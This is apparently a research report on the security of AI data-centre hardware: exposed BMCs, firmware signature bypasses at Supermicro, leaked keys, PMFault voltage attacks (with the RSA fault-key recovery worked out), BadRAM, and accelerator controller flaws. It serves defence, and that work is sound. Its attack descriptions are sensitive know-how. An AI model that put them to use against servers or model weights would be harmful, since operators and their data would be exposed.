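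The companies behind these numbers also have a commercial interest in the problem, since Lava offers data centre security and runZero sells software that finds exposed devices. Some evidence comes from other sources. SANS Internet Storm Center, a monitoring project run by a security training organisation, found 21,469 exposed HPE interfaces across three generations in an earlier Shodan search, many of them with outdated firmware. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks internet threats, has a standing report on exposed IPMI and rates such exposure as high severity. Moore has also made the scanner open source, so other researchers can repeat the measurements.

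### The flaws runZero found in 2026

Moore's team, making heavy use of language models, examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 flaws in products from 31 of those vendors. Moore rated nine flaws as critical and 14 as high risk. H3C and Dell had the most flaws, with 12 each, but these counts partly reflect how closely the team looked at each product.

These are the main classes, with the vendors that TechSpot names:

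| Class of flaw | What the attacker must already have | Effect | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the IPMI login sequence | Network access to the BMC | A limited session without a password | HPE, Supermicro, OpenBMC, H3C, NVIDIA |
| Encryption and integrity checks that the BMC doesn't enforce | Network access and the identifier of an active session | Commands run with that session's privileges | HPE, Supermicro, older Intel systems |
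| Predictable session identifiers | Network access while somebody is logged in | Takes over that person's session | Supermicro, among others |
| Memory errors before login | Network access to the BMC | Runs the attacker's code on the BMC | HPE |
| Secret keys included in public firmware | The firmware file and access to the BMC or its traffic | Logs in or decrypts traffic | Supermicro, OpenBMC, Huawei, Dell |
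| Weak checks on firmware or saved settings | An administrator login | Installs an implant that survives restarts | Supermicro, H3C, Dell |

Moore also found web and Redfish interfaces that pass a user's input on as commands or database queries. An attacker needs an administrator's login to exploit some of these flaws, but at least one can be exploited without logging in.

A flaw in OpenBMC's shared code can end up in many companies' products, and each company has to ship the fix. OpenBMC's users include server makers and, according to Moore, the very large cloud companies that design their own machines. Moore's results also cover BlueField-3, the network card in NVIDIA's DGX B200.

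The evidence is stronger for some flaws than for others. Moore's team tested on nine physical servers, covering five models from two vendors, and ran some other firmware in emulators. For the rest, it relied on reading decompiled code. Moore says that most of the team's initial leads were wrong, and that the slides mark results the team couldn't prove.

Some of the classes above aren't new. *VU#163057*, a repost of a warning from the US vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, describes BMCs from several manufacturers that use weak random session values and fail to enforce agreed session protections, the same kinds of weakness as two of the classes. Moore, however, counts only one protocol-layer flaw published between 2013 and this research, a login bypass in OpenBMC that Google's researchers reported in 2021 and the project fixed.

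By August 2026, Moore had drafted 35 advisories covering eight vendors and reserved a CVE number for each. The DEF CON slides leave out one part of the talk "while the vendors catch up on disclosure". The OpenBMC findings came out in September, but in early December runZero's page on the research still listed no fixed versions and advised customers to watch for each vendor's advisories. Until those appear, an operator may not know whether a particular server has a fix, and can only restrict who can reach the BMC.

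### Attacks on record

Attackers were using BMCs to get into servers by 2017 or 2018, according to Moore's timeline. It describes CVE-2017-12542, a login bypass in HPE's iLO 4, as the most exploited iLO flaw. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8, and an attacker needed only network access to exploit it. HPE fixed it in firmware version 2.53, but SANS Internet Storm Center later found many exposed iLO 4 controllers running older versions. The timeline also includes JungleSec, ransomware whose operators got into servers through BMCs in 2018.

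In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz reported a more advanced case, iLOBleed, an implant that had been in the firmware of HPE iLO 4 controllers since about 2020. It could wipe the host's disks on command, and it survived reinstalling the operating system. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and stayed in place. It apparently went unreported for about a year, which suggests that other implants could also remain hidden for a long time.

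On 25 June 2025, CVE-2024-54085 became the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. It is a login bypass in the Redfish interface of AMI's MegaRAC firmware, and a remote attacker who can reach that interface can take full control of the BMC without an account. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* credits Eclypsium with discovering the flaw and gives it a severity score of 10. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw's publication date as 11 March 2025.

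Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially exposed servers online, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*. Far more servers give out password codes, but the servers Eclypsium found were at risk even if their passwords were strong. An attacker could install malware, tamper with firmware, or permanently disable or physically damage the server.

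The listing of CVE-2024-54085 in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is good evidence that somebody has used it, but not of who did so, how often or against whom. The catalogue is also an incomplete history of BMC attacks. It began only in 2021 and had no BMC entry until seven years after JungleSec. According to the hosts of an Eclypsium podcast, CISA normally lists a flaw only once a patch exists.

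These cases don't settle whether states attack BMCs. Moore doesn't name a culprit for JungleSec or iLOBleed, and a state that wanted to copy model weights would have good reason to avoid the ransomware and disk wiping that exposed these attacks.

Lava found a more recent case during its 2026 study, a ransom note on the login page of an exposed iLO 4. The attacker claimed to have encrypted the server's data and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Help Net Security reports that nobody has confirmed the encryption. Somebody had clearly gained enough access to change the page, but Lava's researchers told Techzine that the note doesn't prove large-scale exploitation.

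## How are firmware updates checked, and how have the checks failed?

An attacker who breaks into a BMC can replace its firmware to keep access even after an administrator changes the passwords or restricts the network. Signed updates should prevent this, but on many Supermicro boards they failed to until January 2026, after researchers had bypassed the first two rounds of fixes. Checks on other products have failed because keys leaked, devices accepted old versions with known flaws, or an attacker's data reached the firmware before it was checked.

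### How a sound update works

1. The vendor calculates a hash of the new firmware image, which changes if any part of the image changes, and signs the hash.
2. The device checks the signature against a public key that nobody can alter, such as one that the manufacturer has burned permanently into the chip.
3. The device refuses images older than its current one. An old image still has a valid signature, even if it contains flaws that the vendor has since fixed.
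4. Every time the device starts, it checks the firmware again and runs only code that passes. Checking updates alone wouldn't catch a change that someone makes directly to the flash chip.
5. The device records what it started, so that attestation can report it.
6. If the firmware fails the check, the device restores a good copy from storage that the firmware can't write to.

Some products use a checksum where they need a signature. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file with a public formula. It can reveal a corrupted download, but it can't stop a forger, who can calculate a new checksum for the altered file. A signature catches forgery because making one requires the vendor's secret key. Moore found one vendor whose firmware images seemed to have only a checksum, and another whose BMC calculates a checksum for an uploaded settings file but ignores the result.

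Administrators can also check a firmware file before they upload it. *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025), by the firmware security company Binarly, advises them to compare the file's hash with the one on the vendor's website. This protects an honest administrator from a tampered download, but it doesn't stop an attacker from uploading a tampered file.

### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

Supermicro's BMCs check signatures with strong standard algorithms, but their method for selecting which parts of a file to check was flawed.

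A firmware image includes a table of its regions, such as the bootloader, which runs first, and the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Broken Trust*, which Ivanov (2025) wrote for Binarly, describes how the BMC checks an uploaded image. The BMC reads the table, calculates a hash of the regions that count as signed, and checks the vendor's signature against that hash, using a public key from its existing firmware.

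The BMC could not reliably tell whether the table came from Supermicro, so whoever made the file could influence which parts the BMC checked. A successful check showed that the file contained genuine Supermicro code, but not that the BMC would run that code. This flaw is CVE-2024-10237. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits Alexander Tereshkin, one of the two NVIDIA researchers who presented the study of AMI firmware. Binarly later searched its firmware collection and found hundreds of affected Supermicro products.

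In January 2025, Supermicro released a fix that limited where the regions could be and which of them could count as signed. The fix still didn't verify that the table was genuine, and Binarly got modified firmware past it (CVE-2025-7937). Binarly also examined the X13SEM-F, a board that used a different kind of table and ran the check in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's main operating system. That check had much the same weakness (CVE-2025-6198).

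The X13SEM-F also had a root of trust, which was meant to detect modified firmware when the BMC started. It checked only the bootloader, so the BMC ran the kernel that Ivanov had modified.

Supermicro fixed both flaws in September 2025. Binarly bypassed both fixes a month later, according to *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a Binarly talk with the same title as Ivanov's article. One of the September fixes had removed the checks that Supermicro added in January.

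| Flaw | What the check missed | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | Whether the table of regions was genuine | January 2025 |
| CVE-2025-7937 | The same, despite new limits on the regions | September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-6198 | The same, on boards with the other kind of table | September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-12006 | Whether the signature covered the table in use | January 2026 |
| CVE-2025-12007 | Whether the signature covered the whole table | January 2026 |

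With the January 2026 patches, any change to the table or the important regions makes the signature check fail. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed the new code on two boards and considers the flaws fixed, but has two reservations. Supermicro still uses the same signing key, so the vulnerable old versions still have valid signatures, and the BMC rejects them only because their layout breaks the new rules. On the X13SEM-F, the new check also runs in the BMC's main operating system instead of the protected environment, so an attacker with root on the BMC could bypass it.

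Exploiting any of these flaws requires a high level of access. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for the September 2025 pair rates them 7.2 for severity and assumes an attacker with high privileges. For CVE-2024-10237, Binarly says administrator rights on either the BMC or the host are enough. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* raises the possibility that an attacker without those rights might trick an administrator into installing the file. Supermicro said it knew of no malicious use of the flaws it disclosed in January and September 2025.

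Someone with administrator access can already do a lot to the server, but the flaws let them keep that access, because modified firmware can survive a restart and a change of passwords. Binarly has an interest in publicising such flaws because it sells a tool that detects them. However, Supermicro confirmed these flaws, and Binarly ran its modified firmware on real hardware.

Binarly also tested the X12STL-F, which avoids the original mistake because its checking code has its own fixed list of regions and doesn't depend on a table in the uploaded file. But Binarly could still run untrusted firmware on it by opening the server and writing directly to the flash chip. The board's BMC chip, an ASPEED AST2600, supports a root of trust, but the feature wasn't enabled.

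### Leaked and shared keys

Anyone with a vendor's secret signing key can make software that the vendor's devices accept as genuine. In a case that Binarly named PKfail, a private key used for Secure Boot was available for six months on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After a leak like this, vendors have to replace the key in every device that trusts it, because taking the file down doesn't undo the leak.

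Test keys are a related risk, because developers don't usually guard them as closely as production keys. In September 2025, Ivanov reported that the latest X13SEM-F firmware still used test keys to check parts of the image at start-up. Supermicro had replied that other code also checks the image with production keys. Ivanov answered that CVE-2025-6198 had just shown that any one of these checks can fail, so each has to be secure.

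Moore found a BMC that reads its public key from a file that users can replace. An attacker who replaces it with their own public key can sign firmware that the BMC will accept, without the vendor's secret key.

The damage from a leaked key also depends on how many devices share it. According to Moore's comparison of password storage, Supermicro encrypts its BMCs' stored passwords with a key that is in the public firmware file, and the same key decrypts the passwords on every BMC in that product line. Lenovo uses a different key for each board and keeps it in a security chip. These keys protect passwords rather than firmware, but vendors also have to choose how many devices share a signing key.

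### Old versions with valid signatures

AMD's confidential computing feature, SEV-SNP, relies on the AMD Security Processor, a smaller processor inside AMD's server processors. In 2024, AMD patched a flaw that let an attacker run code on the Security Processor. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) warns that someone could bring the flaw back by installing firmware from before the patch. Supermicro lists new start-up firmware that addresses this for three generations of its AMD boards.

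The attack requires physical access, which AMD excludes from the threats SEV-SNP is meant to stop. This exclusion may be reasonable for many customers, but it is less reassuring for an AI company that expects a state to bribe a technician or tamper with hardware.

The X13SEM-F had a simpler version of the problem. Before the January 2026 patches, an administrator could install an older BMC version over a newer one. But a strict ban on old versions also prevents the operator from going back if an update causes trouble.

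Secure Boot has a similar weakness, because it accepts any start-up program with a trusted signature unless that program is on a block list. *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that eleven forgotten shims with Microsoft signatures can bypass Secure Boot on almost any machine. Shims are small programs that Linux systems use to start under Secure Boot. An attacker must be able to change what the machine boots, but doesn't have to forge a signature.

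Microsoft dealt with another such flaw, CVE-2025-3052, by adding 14 entries to the block list, which protects only the machines that receive the new list. Matrosov and Pagani describe HybridPetya, a malware sample found by the security company ESET, which uses a vulnerable signed program to bypass Secure Boot on outdated systems.

### Flaws in code that runs before the check

A device has to receive and read an update file before it can check the file's signature. A flaw in the code that receives and reads the file may let an attacker take over the device before the check runs.

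The most serious recent example is CVE-2026-97631, a buffer overflow in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the host's start-up firmware (UEFI). TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, disclosed it on 22 October 2026 with a severity score of 9.5. The flaw is in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over the network, which companies often do when setting up many servers at once.

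An attacker doesn't need a password, but has to reach the machine over the network during the short time it is booting this way. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the attacker can always crash the machine, but needs to know its exact firmware build to run code on it. In a lab, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

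The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Google found it in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models, and an internal Anthropic model found it independently in early September, working only from the code. That part of EDK II had been without a maintainer since mid-2023, even though researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in it in January 2024.

TianoCore has fixed the source code, but each manufacturer has to build the fix into its own firmware and each operator has to install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months.

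BMCs have had similar problems. Alongside CVE-2024-10237, Supermicro patched two buffer overflows in the code that reads a firmware image during the signature check (CVE-2024-10238 and CVE-2024-10239). An attacker with administrator access could use them to run code on the BMC without needing it to accept a forged image. Moore reports an overflow during another vendor's verification, and BMC code for PLDM updates that relies on the lengths stated in a file before checking the signature.

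Matrosov and Pagani report on Binarly's collection of about 80,000 images of UEFI, hosts' start-up firmware, from the past decade or so. The average number of flaws per image is falling, but 98% of the firmware released in 2025 had at least one high-severity flaw. That figure covers flaws of all kinds, most of which probably don't let an attacker bypass a signature check.

Moore's own results on BMCs are more encouraging. The team found it much easier to gain administrator or root access to a BMC than to use that access to replace its firmware.

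### Why reinstalling the operating system doesn't clean a controller

After a break-in, administrators often erase a server's disks and reinstall the operating system. This removes malware from the disks, but as Moore points out, the BMC's firmware, settings and user accounts are on a separate flash chip, which a reinstall doesn't change. Replacing the disks doesn't change it either. The firmware in the server's network cards and accelerators would also remain.

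Installing new BMC firmware may not remove an implant, because the old firmware usually carries out the update and then reports the new version number. The implant can fake both, as iLOBleed did on HPE's controllers.

An implant may not need to change the firmware. On the BMC that ignores its checksum, an attacker with administrator access can upload a settings file that makes the BMC run the attacker's code with root privileges every time it starts. Moore tested this on about four generations of the product and found that resetting the BMC doesn't remove the code. Moore rates the flaw, CVE-2026-65221, as medium risk, and runZero had listed no fixed version by early December.

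A more reliable way to clean a BMC is to rewrite its flash chip from outside, without relying on any software already on the BMC. A technician can do this with a flash programmer, the kind of tool Binarly used on the X12STL-F, but that would be slow in a data centre with thousands of servers. An independent chip that can check and restore the flash by itself is more practical.

### Root-of-trust chips and Caliptra

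In its 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, NIST calls for protection (only authentic updates can change the firmware), detection (the device can discover unauthorised changes) and recovery (the device can restore a good copy). On the X13SEM-F, protection failed when the BMC accepted Ivanov's file, and detection failed when the root of trust didn't check the kernel.

A separate root-of-trust chip can provide all three. It can check the BMC's flash before letting the BMC start, and replace a bad image with a copy that the BMC can't alter. An attacker who controls the BMC doesn't automatically control this chip. NVIDIA's firmware list for the DGX B200, a recent accelerator server, includes several roots of trust, but it doesn't show how well they would resist an attack.

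Caliptra builds the root of trust into the main chips instead. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes it as a block for data-centre processors, GPUs and drives, with a public specification and open-source hardware design and firmware. Microsoft started the project with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022. Newer features let owners endorse the code their devices run. They also help a device recover by loading firmware as it starts.

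The founders wanted more openness and consistency. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft argued for both when the companies announced the project, in a statement published by the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. Supermicro's history supports the argument for consistency, because Binarly found at least three different ways of checking firmware in the company's products.

The drawback is that a flaw in a shared design can affect everyone who uses it. Openness alone doesn't guarantee close attention, since EDK II was also open source and its flaw went unreported for 18 years. Caliptra may get closer attention than an unmaintained part of EDK II did, because large companies back it and its purpose is narrower.

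It is unclear which accelerator servers now on sale contain Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written after the 2022 announcement, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in the computing, networking and storage chips they buy. Microsoft has since reported "broad adoption", though it helped found the project and so has reason to be positive. According to Converge Digest, AMD planned for its MI400 accelerator, due in 2026, to support the Open Compute Project's attestation standard, but a chip can support attestation without using Caliptra. Work on Caliptra has continued. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed sessions on it and a related project at an industry summit that October, with speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

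Beyond a chip's feature list, buyers need to know whether the server maker turned on the root of trust and how much of the firmware it checks. Supermicro hadn't turned on the root of trust in the X12STL-F.

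## What risks do the low-speed buses inside a server add?

Most of the low-speed buses inside a server have no passwords. Their designers assumed that every part in the case was trustworthy, so a part often only had to be attached to the bus to be accepted. That assumption fails if an attacker takes over a part or replaces it.

Researchers have used these buses to steal a key from a protected area of a processor, to destroy processors, and to defeat AMD's protection for virtual machines. Some of these attacks need only software, while others need physical access to the hardware at least once. None of the attacks reached an accelerator's memory.

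### A shared network port

When a BMC shares the host's network card, the card picks out the BMC's traffic by hardware address and virtual network and sends it over NC-SI.

The operator's network plan may show a separate management port that the BMC isn't using. Access rules that let outsiders reach the server may then also let them reach the BMC's login, a result Moore calls "surprise public IPMI".

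According to Moore, the board's designer originally chooses between a shared and a dedicated port, years before anyone plans the network. An IPMI command can change that choice later. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco require an administrator's account for this, but Huawei accepts an account one privilege level lower. Operators therefore need to check the current setting as well as the original wiring.

Port sharing exposes the management controller's login but doesn't bypass it, and a dedicated port solves the problem. Moore lists a dedicated port last among six recommended measures, well below turning off IPMI.

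### Components that report their own identity

When a BMC queries components over MCTP, they reply with descriptions of themselves. Moore reported in 2026 that nothing authenticated these replies on the path the team examined, so the BMC would accept any description a component sent.

A component's replies also include their own length and item count, and the BMC relies on those numbers when it reads the replies. Moore found that, as a result, the code for PLDM, the companion standard, could overrun its memory. Such errors sometimes let an attacker run code, but Moore's slides don't include a working attack from a component.

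The attacker would first need to control something on the bus. Moore's examples are a counterfeit part, a second-hand riser (a board that holds expansion cards) and a network card with flawed firmware. The first two require access to the hardware or its supply chain, but an attacker might be able to exploit a network card's firmware remotely. AI servers have many possible starting points because many of their components have their own firmware.

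### Voltage control

Servers use PMBus to monitor and adjust voltage regulators, the chips that supply power to the processor. A processor produces errors if its voltage is too low, and can burn out if it is too high.

*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that an attacker could cause both on a Supermicro X11SSL-CF, a server board with an Intel Xeon processor and an ASPEED AST2400 BMC. By default, the board connected the regulator to a bus that the BMC could also use. The attacker needed root on the host or a login for the BMC, but not physical access.

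The first experiment targeted SGX, an Intel feature that protects a small area of memory, called an enclave, even from the host's operating system. The researchers lowered the voltage while a program inside an enclave was signing data with a secret RSA key.

A single wrong signature can reveal an RSA private key. The public key contains N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, the program calculates the signature separately for p and for q, then combines the results. Suppose the low voltage spoils only the calculation for q. If s is the faulty signature, e the public exponent and m the signed value, then sᵉ − m is a multiple of p but not of q. The greatest common divisor of that number and N is therefore p, and dividing N by p gives q.

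The researchers ran 253 tests in about nine hours. They got faults in 194 of them and recovered the correct private key in 66, or 26% of all tests.

Intel had already blocked an earlier attack of this kind by disabling a voltage control in the processor. That fix didn't help here because the commands reached the regulator by another route. SGX's attestation couldn't reveal the problem either, since it doesn't cover the BMC or the board's wiring.

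In the second experiment, the researchers raised the processor's voltage to about 2.84 volts, above its specified maximum of 1.52. This destroyed the processor within seconds. They repeated the test on a second processor and then stopped, partly because of the cost.

Two more Supermicro X11 models crashed when the researchers lowered the voltage. On an ASRock board, an attacker with root on the host could cut the processor's power, and an administrator then had to go to the server and unplug it to recover it. A newer Supermicro X12 board resisted the attacks because it required signed BMC firmware, filtered messages to the bus, and didn't connect the regulator to the host.

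Supermicro's *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023) nevertheless lists the X12 line as affected, along with X11, H11 and H12. The researchers tested only one X12 model, which Supermicro had supplied, so the advisory is the better guide for owners of other models. Supermicro's fix for the flaw, CVE-2022-43309, is signed BMC firmware.

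Chen and Oswald doubted that signing would be enough, because another flaw could give an attacker access to the same bus. They recommended regulators with a voltage limit built into the hardware, which would prevent the damage however the attacker got in. To guard against theft, they wanted processors to monitor their own supply voltage.

It is unclear how many current servers have a similar weakness. Moore found commands for sending messages to I2C devices in the firmware of 17 of 19 vendors, but this doesn't show which boards connect a processor's regulator to the bus or filter the messages. The PMFault experiments were on host processors. A stolen enclave key would help a thief get model weights only if the operator used that key to protect them, and destroying processors is sabotage rather than theft.

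### Memory modules that report the wrong size

Every memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size and layout. When the host starts, it reads this chip over I2C and uses the information to map memory addresses to physical locations. The chip provides no proof that its contents are genuine.

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, first disclosed in December 2024, that altered the chip on a memory module so that the module appeared to be twice its real size. The processor then used one more address bit than the module needed, and the module ignored the extra bit. As a result, two addresses that differed only in that bit led to the same location. The processor's access rules apply to addresses, so an attacker could use the second address to get around a rule that protected the first.

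The researchers used this against SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential computing feature, which normally prevents the software that manages virtual machines from overwriting their memory. The duplicate addresses let the researchers overwrite that memory and make the attestation report for a modified virtual machine match that of the approved one. A customer who relied on the report could have sent secrets to a machine under the attacker's control.

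The attacker needs control of the host's software and, in the original attack, brief access to a memory module. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, says the equipment costs about $10 and suggests that a dishonest employee or someone in the supply chain could do it. The attack leaves no extra hardware in the server, and after accessing the module, the attacker can carry out the remaining steps remotely.

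AMD responded with firmware that looks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Attestation reports now show whether the check succeeded, so a customer can refuse to use a server that hasn't passed it. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* covers third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors and rates the flaw, CVE-2024-21944, as medium severity. In the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes*, David Oswald, who worked on both PMFault and BadRAM, expected most cloud providers to have installed the firmware update.

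Intel's current confidential computing features already had a similar check. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) explains that Intel also uses some of the spare bits in error-correcting memory to mark protected data. An ordinary read of marked data returns a fixed value instead of the contents. Because the mark is stored with the data, it still works if somebody uses a different address.

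A check at start-up can't detect a change made later. According to a conference abstract republished by cysecstream (2026), this lets a $50 device between the processor and the memory get past both companies' start-up checks, though an attacker has to install it in the machine.

### Software attacks and physical access

Attacks that normally require physical access can sometimes be carried out through software. Wilke examined 24 memory modules and found that two, both for desktops, had no write protection on their size information, which might let software change it. All 14 server modules in the survey had the protection, although someone with physical access could remove it.

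*Download More RAM* (Collins, Chothia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-only version of the attack that works on Windows PCs with unprotected memory modules. An attacker with administrator rights could read and change any memory, including areas that Windows protects from administrators. *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (University of Birmingham, 2026) reports that Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA each sold at least one product line without the protection.

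Microsoft released a partial fix in April 2026 that blocks the current attack if Secure Boot is on. Corsair added a tool that lets owners lock their modules. The study concerned consumer memory, so it is weak evidence about AI servers, but it shows why server buyers should confirm that the modules are locked.

Debug ports also vary in the access they require. JTAG, which gives engineers low-level control of a chip, normally requires a connection to the circuit board. Manufacturers commonly disable it or lock it with a key before selling a product. A serial debug port can be easier to reach. Moore lists one among the Pantsdown bridges, which let host software reach the memory of ASPEED's BMC chips.

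| Weakness | What the attacker must already have | Physical access | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network port | Network access to the server's port | No | Use a dedicated port |
| Unauthenticated MCTP replies | Control of a component on the bus | To swap a part, but perhaps not to exploit its firmware | runZero had listed no fixed versions by early December 2026 |
| PMFault | Root on the host, or a BMC login | No | Signed BMC firmware; some newer boards also filter messages |
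| BadRAM on AMD servers | Control of the host's software and an altered module | Once, if the module is locked | Firmware check at start-up |
| Download More RAM | Administrator rights on a Windows PC with unlocked modules | No | Partial Windows fix; locking the modules |
| JTAG left enabled | A connection to the board | Usually | Disable or lock the port |

An attacker can repeat a software attack across many servers once they have the necessary access. Physical attacks are harder to repeat, though a state may still find them worthwhile.

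### Checking components with SPDM

The main response to untrustworthy components is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from DMTF, the industry body that also publishes Redfish and MCTP. It gives the BMC, or a separate root of trust, a way to check a component:

1. The component sends a certificate that links its public key to its manufacturer.
2. The BMC sends a random number, and the component signs it with its private key. A copied certificate isn't enough to pass this test.
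3. The component sends signed measurements of its firmware.
4. The BMC, or a service that the operator runs, compares these with the values the manufacturer has published.

The two sides can then set up an encrypted connection. SPDM messages can travel over MCTP, so manufacturers can add these checks without replacing the bus.

By 2022, standards for PCIe security and for data-centre drives had adopted SPDM, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022). NVIDIA introduced SPDM support with its BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7 network devices. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how administrators can retrieve attestation results for two roots of trust on a BlueField card, one for its processor and network functions and one for its BMC. SPDM became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Collection* (2026).

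SPDM support in BMC software has been less mature. An earlier OpenBMC design document describes the project's support as experimental. There appears to be no public count of how many servers use SPDM. A product that supports it provides no protection until an operator checks the results and acts on them.

Like a firmware signature, SPDM can't show that genuine firmware is free of flaws, so a network card running a flawed official release still passes the check. Once the flaw is known, the operator can use the measurements to find the affected cards and require an update. But if an attacker takes over a card while it is running, the measurements taken when it last started may not change.

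Like other forms of attestation, SPDM fails if the signing key leaks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret behind their attestation keys. AMD's system is separate from SPDM, but the attack shows that such a leak can happen without physical access.

The simplest parts may be unable to take part in authentication. The chips that report memory size in the BadRAM study had none, and the voltage regulator in the PMFault study offered only a 16-bit passcode. An attacker could try all 65,536 combinations. For parts like these, operators depend on write protection, fixed voltage limits and restrictions on what else can use the bus.

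## What is different about an accelerator cluster?

An accelerator cluster has more management controllers than an ordinary server room. In a rented cluster, companies with no reason to trust each other may share the networks that connect those controllers. AMD and NVIDIA have each disclosed flaws in the controllers on their accelerator boards. Neither describes any of these flaws as exposing accelerator memory, which holds the weights.

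Careless configuration has caused more visible problems. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran from April to July 2026 on 25 neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The testers found BMC networks open to customers, and InfiniBand networks on which one customer could list other customers' machines. But the most serious break-in came through software that several customers shared.

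### More controllers in each rack

Lenovo's *Remove the HMC module* shows that on one GB200 board the HMC, the controller for the part of the server that holds the GPUs, is a separate card that a technician can unscrew. Cables connect it to the host's board. Administrators can reset both the HMC and the BMC over Redfish and change write protection, according to NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 User Guide*.

Some newer designs put the BMC on a plug-in module too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building checks on AI chip use into hardware, describes DC-SCM, a standard for such modules. NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, the NVL72, is mostly compatible with it. If a security problem needs new hardware, the operator can replace the module and keep the motherboard.

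The controllers also share software. *nvidia-pcm* (Singh, 2026) describes a tool for NVBMC, NVIDIA's OpenBMC-based firmware. The tool identifies the hardware at start-up and loads the matching settings, so one firmware image can serve several GPU platforms. NVIDIA then has fewer images to patch, but the platforms also share any flaws in the image.

According to Lenovo's *Management options*, every device in a GB300 NVL72 rack has its own management interface, including the switch for the management network. An NVLink switch tray runs an operating system called NVOS, and its BMC has a separate network port. NVIDIA says some cloud providers require this separation between managing the switch and controlling its traffic. NVIDIA's cluster software collects readings from the power shelves and the cooling distribution units, which circulate coolant to the racks.

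Data centres may have other remote-control equipment unrelated to the accelerator's maker, such as switchable power strips, serial console servers and KVM devices. Moore calls this class of equipment "the official backdoors for important systems". A KVM device gives an administrator a server's keyboard, screen and mouse over the network, much as a BMC does, and locking down the BMC doesn't block that access.

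Moore's team also looked at power equipment from APC, Eaton, Tripp Lite and ServerTech. Its firmware contains no Linux system to unpack, so the team had to read the raw images. An attacker who controls power or cooling equipment could shut down a cluster, but this equipment doesn't handle the model's data.

### Flaws in the accelerator boards' controllers

AMD's MI300X accelerators have a satellite management controller that accepts Redfish commands. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes three flaws in how the controller checks those commands. AMD disclosed another flaw in May 2026, this one in the remote management firmware of four accelerator models. NVIDIA's HGX management controller (HMC) has also had flaws. NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025) describes one in the eight-GPU boards of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and INCIBE's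 *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes one in newer boards.

| Controller | Flaw | What the attacker must already have | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | CVE-2024-21927 and CVE-2024-21936 | Privileges to send Redfish commands | Management services crash and restart | GPU firmware update |
| AMD MI300X | CVE-2024-21935 | Privileges to send Redfish commands | Deletes the controller's files, which may corrupt data | GPU firmware update |
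| AMD MI300A, MI300X, MI308X and MI325X | CVE-2024-21950 | Privileged access | Reads a limited area of memory outside the intended bounds | None planned |
| NVIDIA HMC on Hopper boards | CVE-2024-0114 | Administrator access to the BMC | Administrator access to the HMC | Firmware update |
| NVIDIA HMC on GB200, GB300 and B300 | CVE-2025-23337 | Administrator access to the BMC | Administrator access to the HMC | Firmware update, September 2025 |

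The first three AMD flaws threaten the service's availability more than its confidentiality. GCVE lists no effect on confidentiality for CVE-2024-21927.

CVE-2024-21950 is more relevant to theft because it lets an attacker read memory, but AMD (2026) rates its severity at only 1.8 out of 10. AMD can't patch the affected code because it locks it at the factory, but it says the firmware contains no GPU data to expose. AMD found the flaw itself, so this claim rests on its own analysis.

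The same AMD bulletin describes a much more serious threat to data, CVE-2024-36323, which is outside the management controller. It could let a malicious virtual machine read and change another virtual machine's data, because the accelerator didn't properly separate access to its image-decoding hardware. AMD gave it a severity score of 8.8 and released a fix for the MI300 series in December 2024. The flaw would have posed little risk to a laboratory that doesn't share its accelerators with outsiders.

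NVIDIA's two flaws require similar access and have similar effects, though they appeared six months apart in different generations of hardware. Both let an attacker who has already broken into the BMC go further. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports that NVIDIA closed the Hopper flaw, and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced the update for the newer boards.

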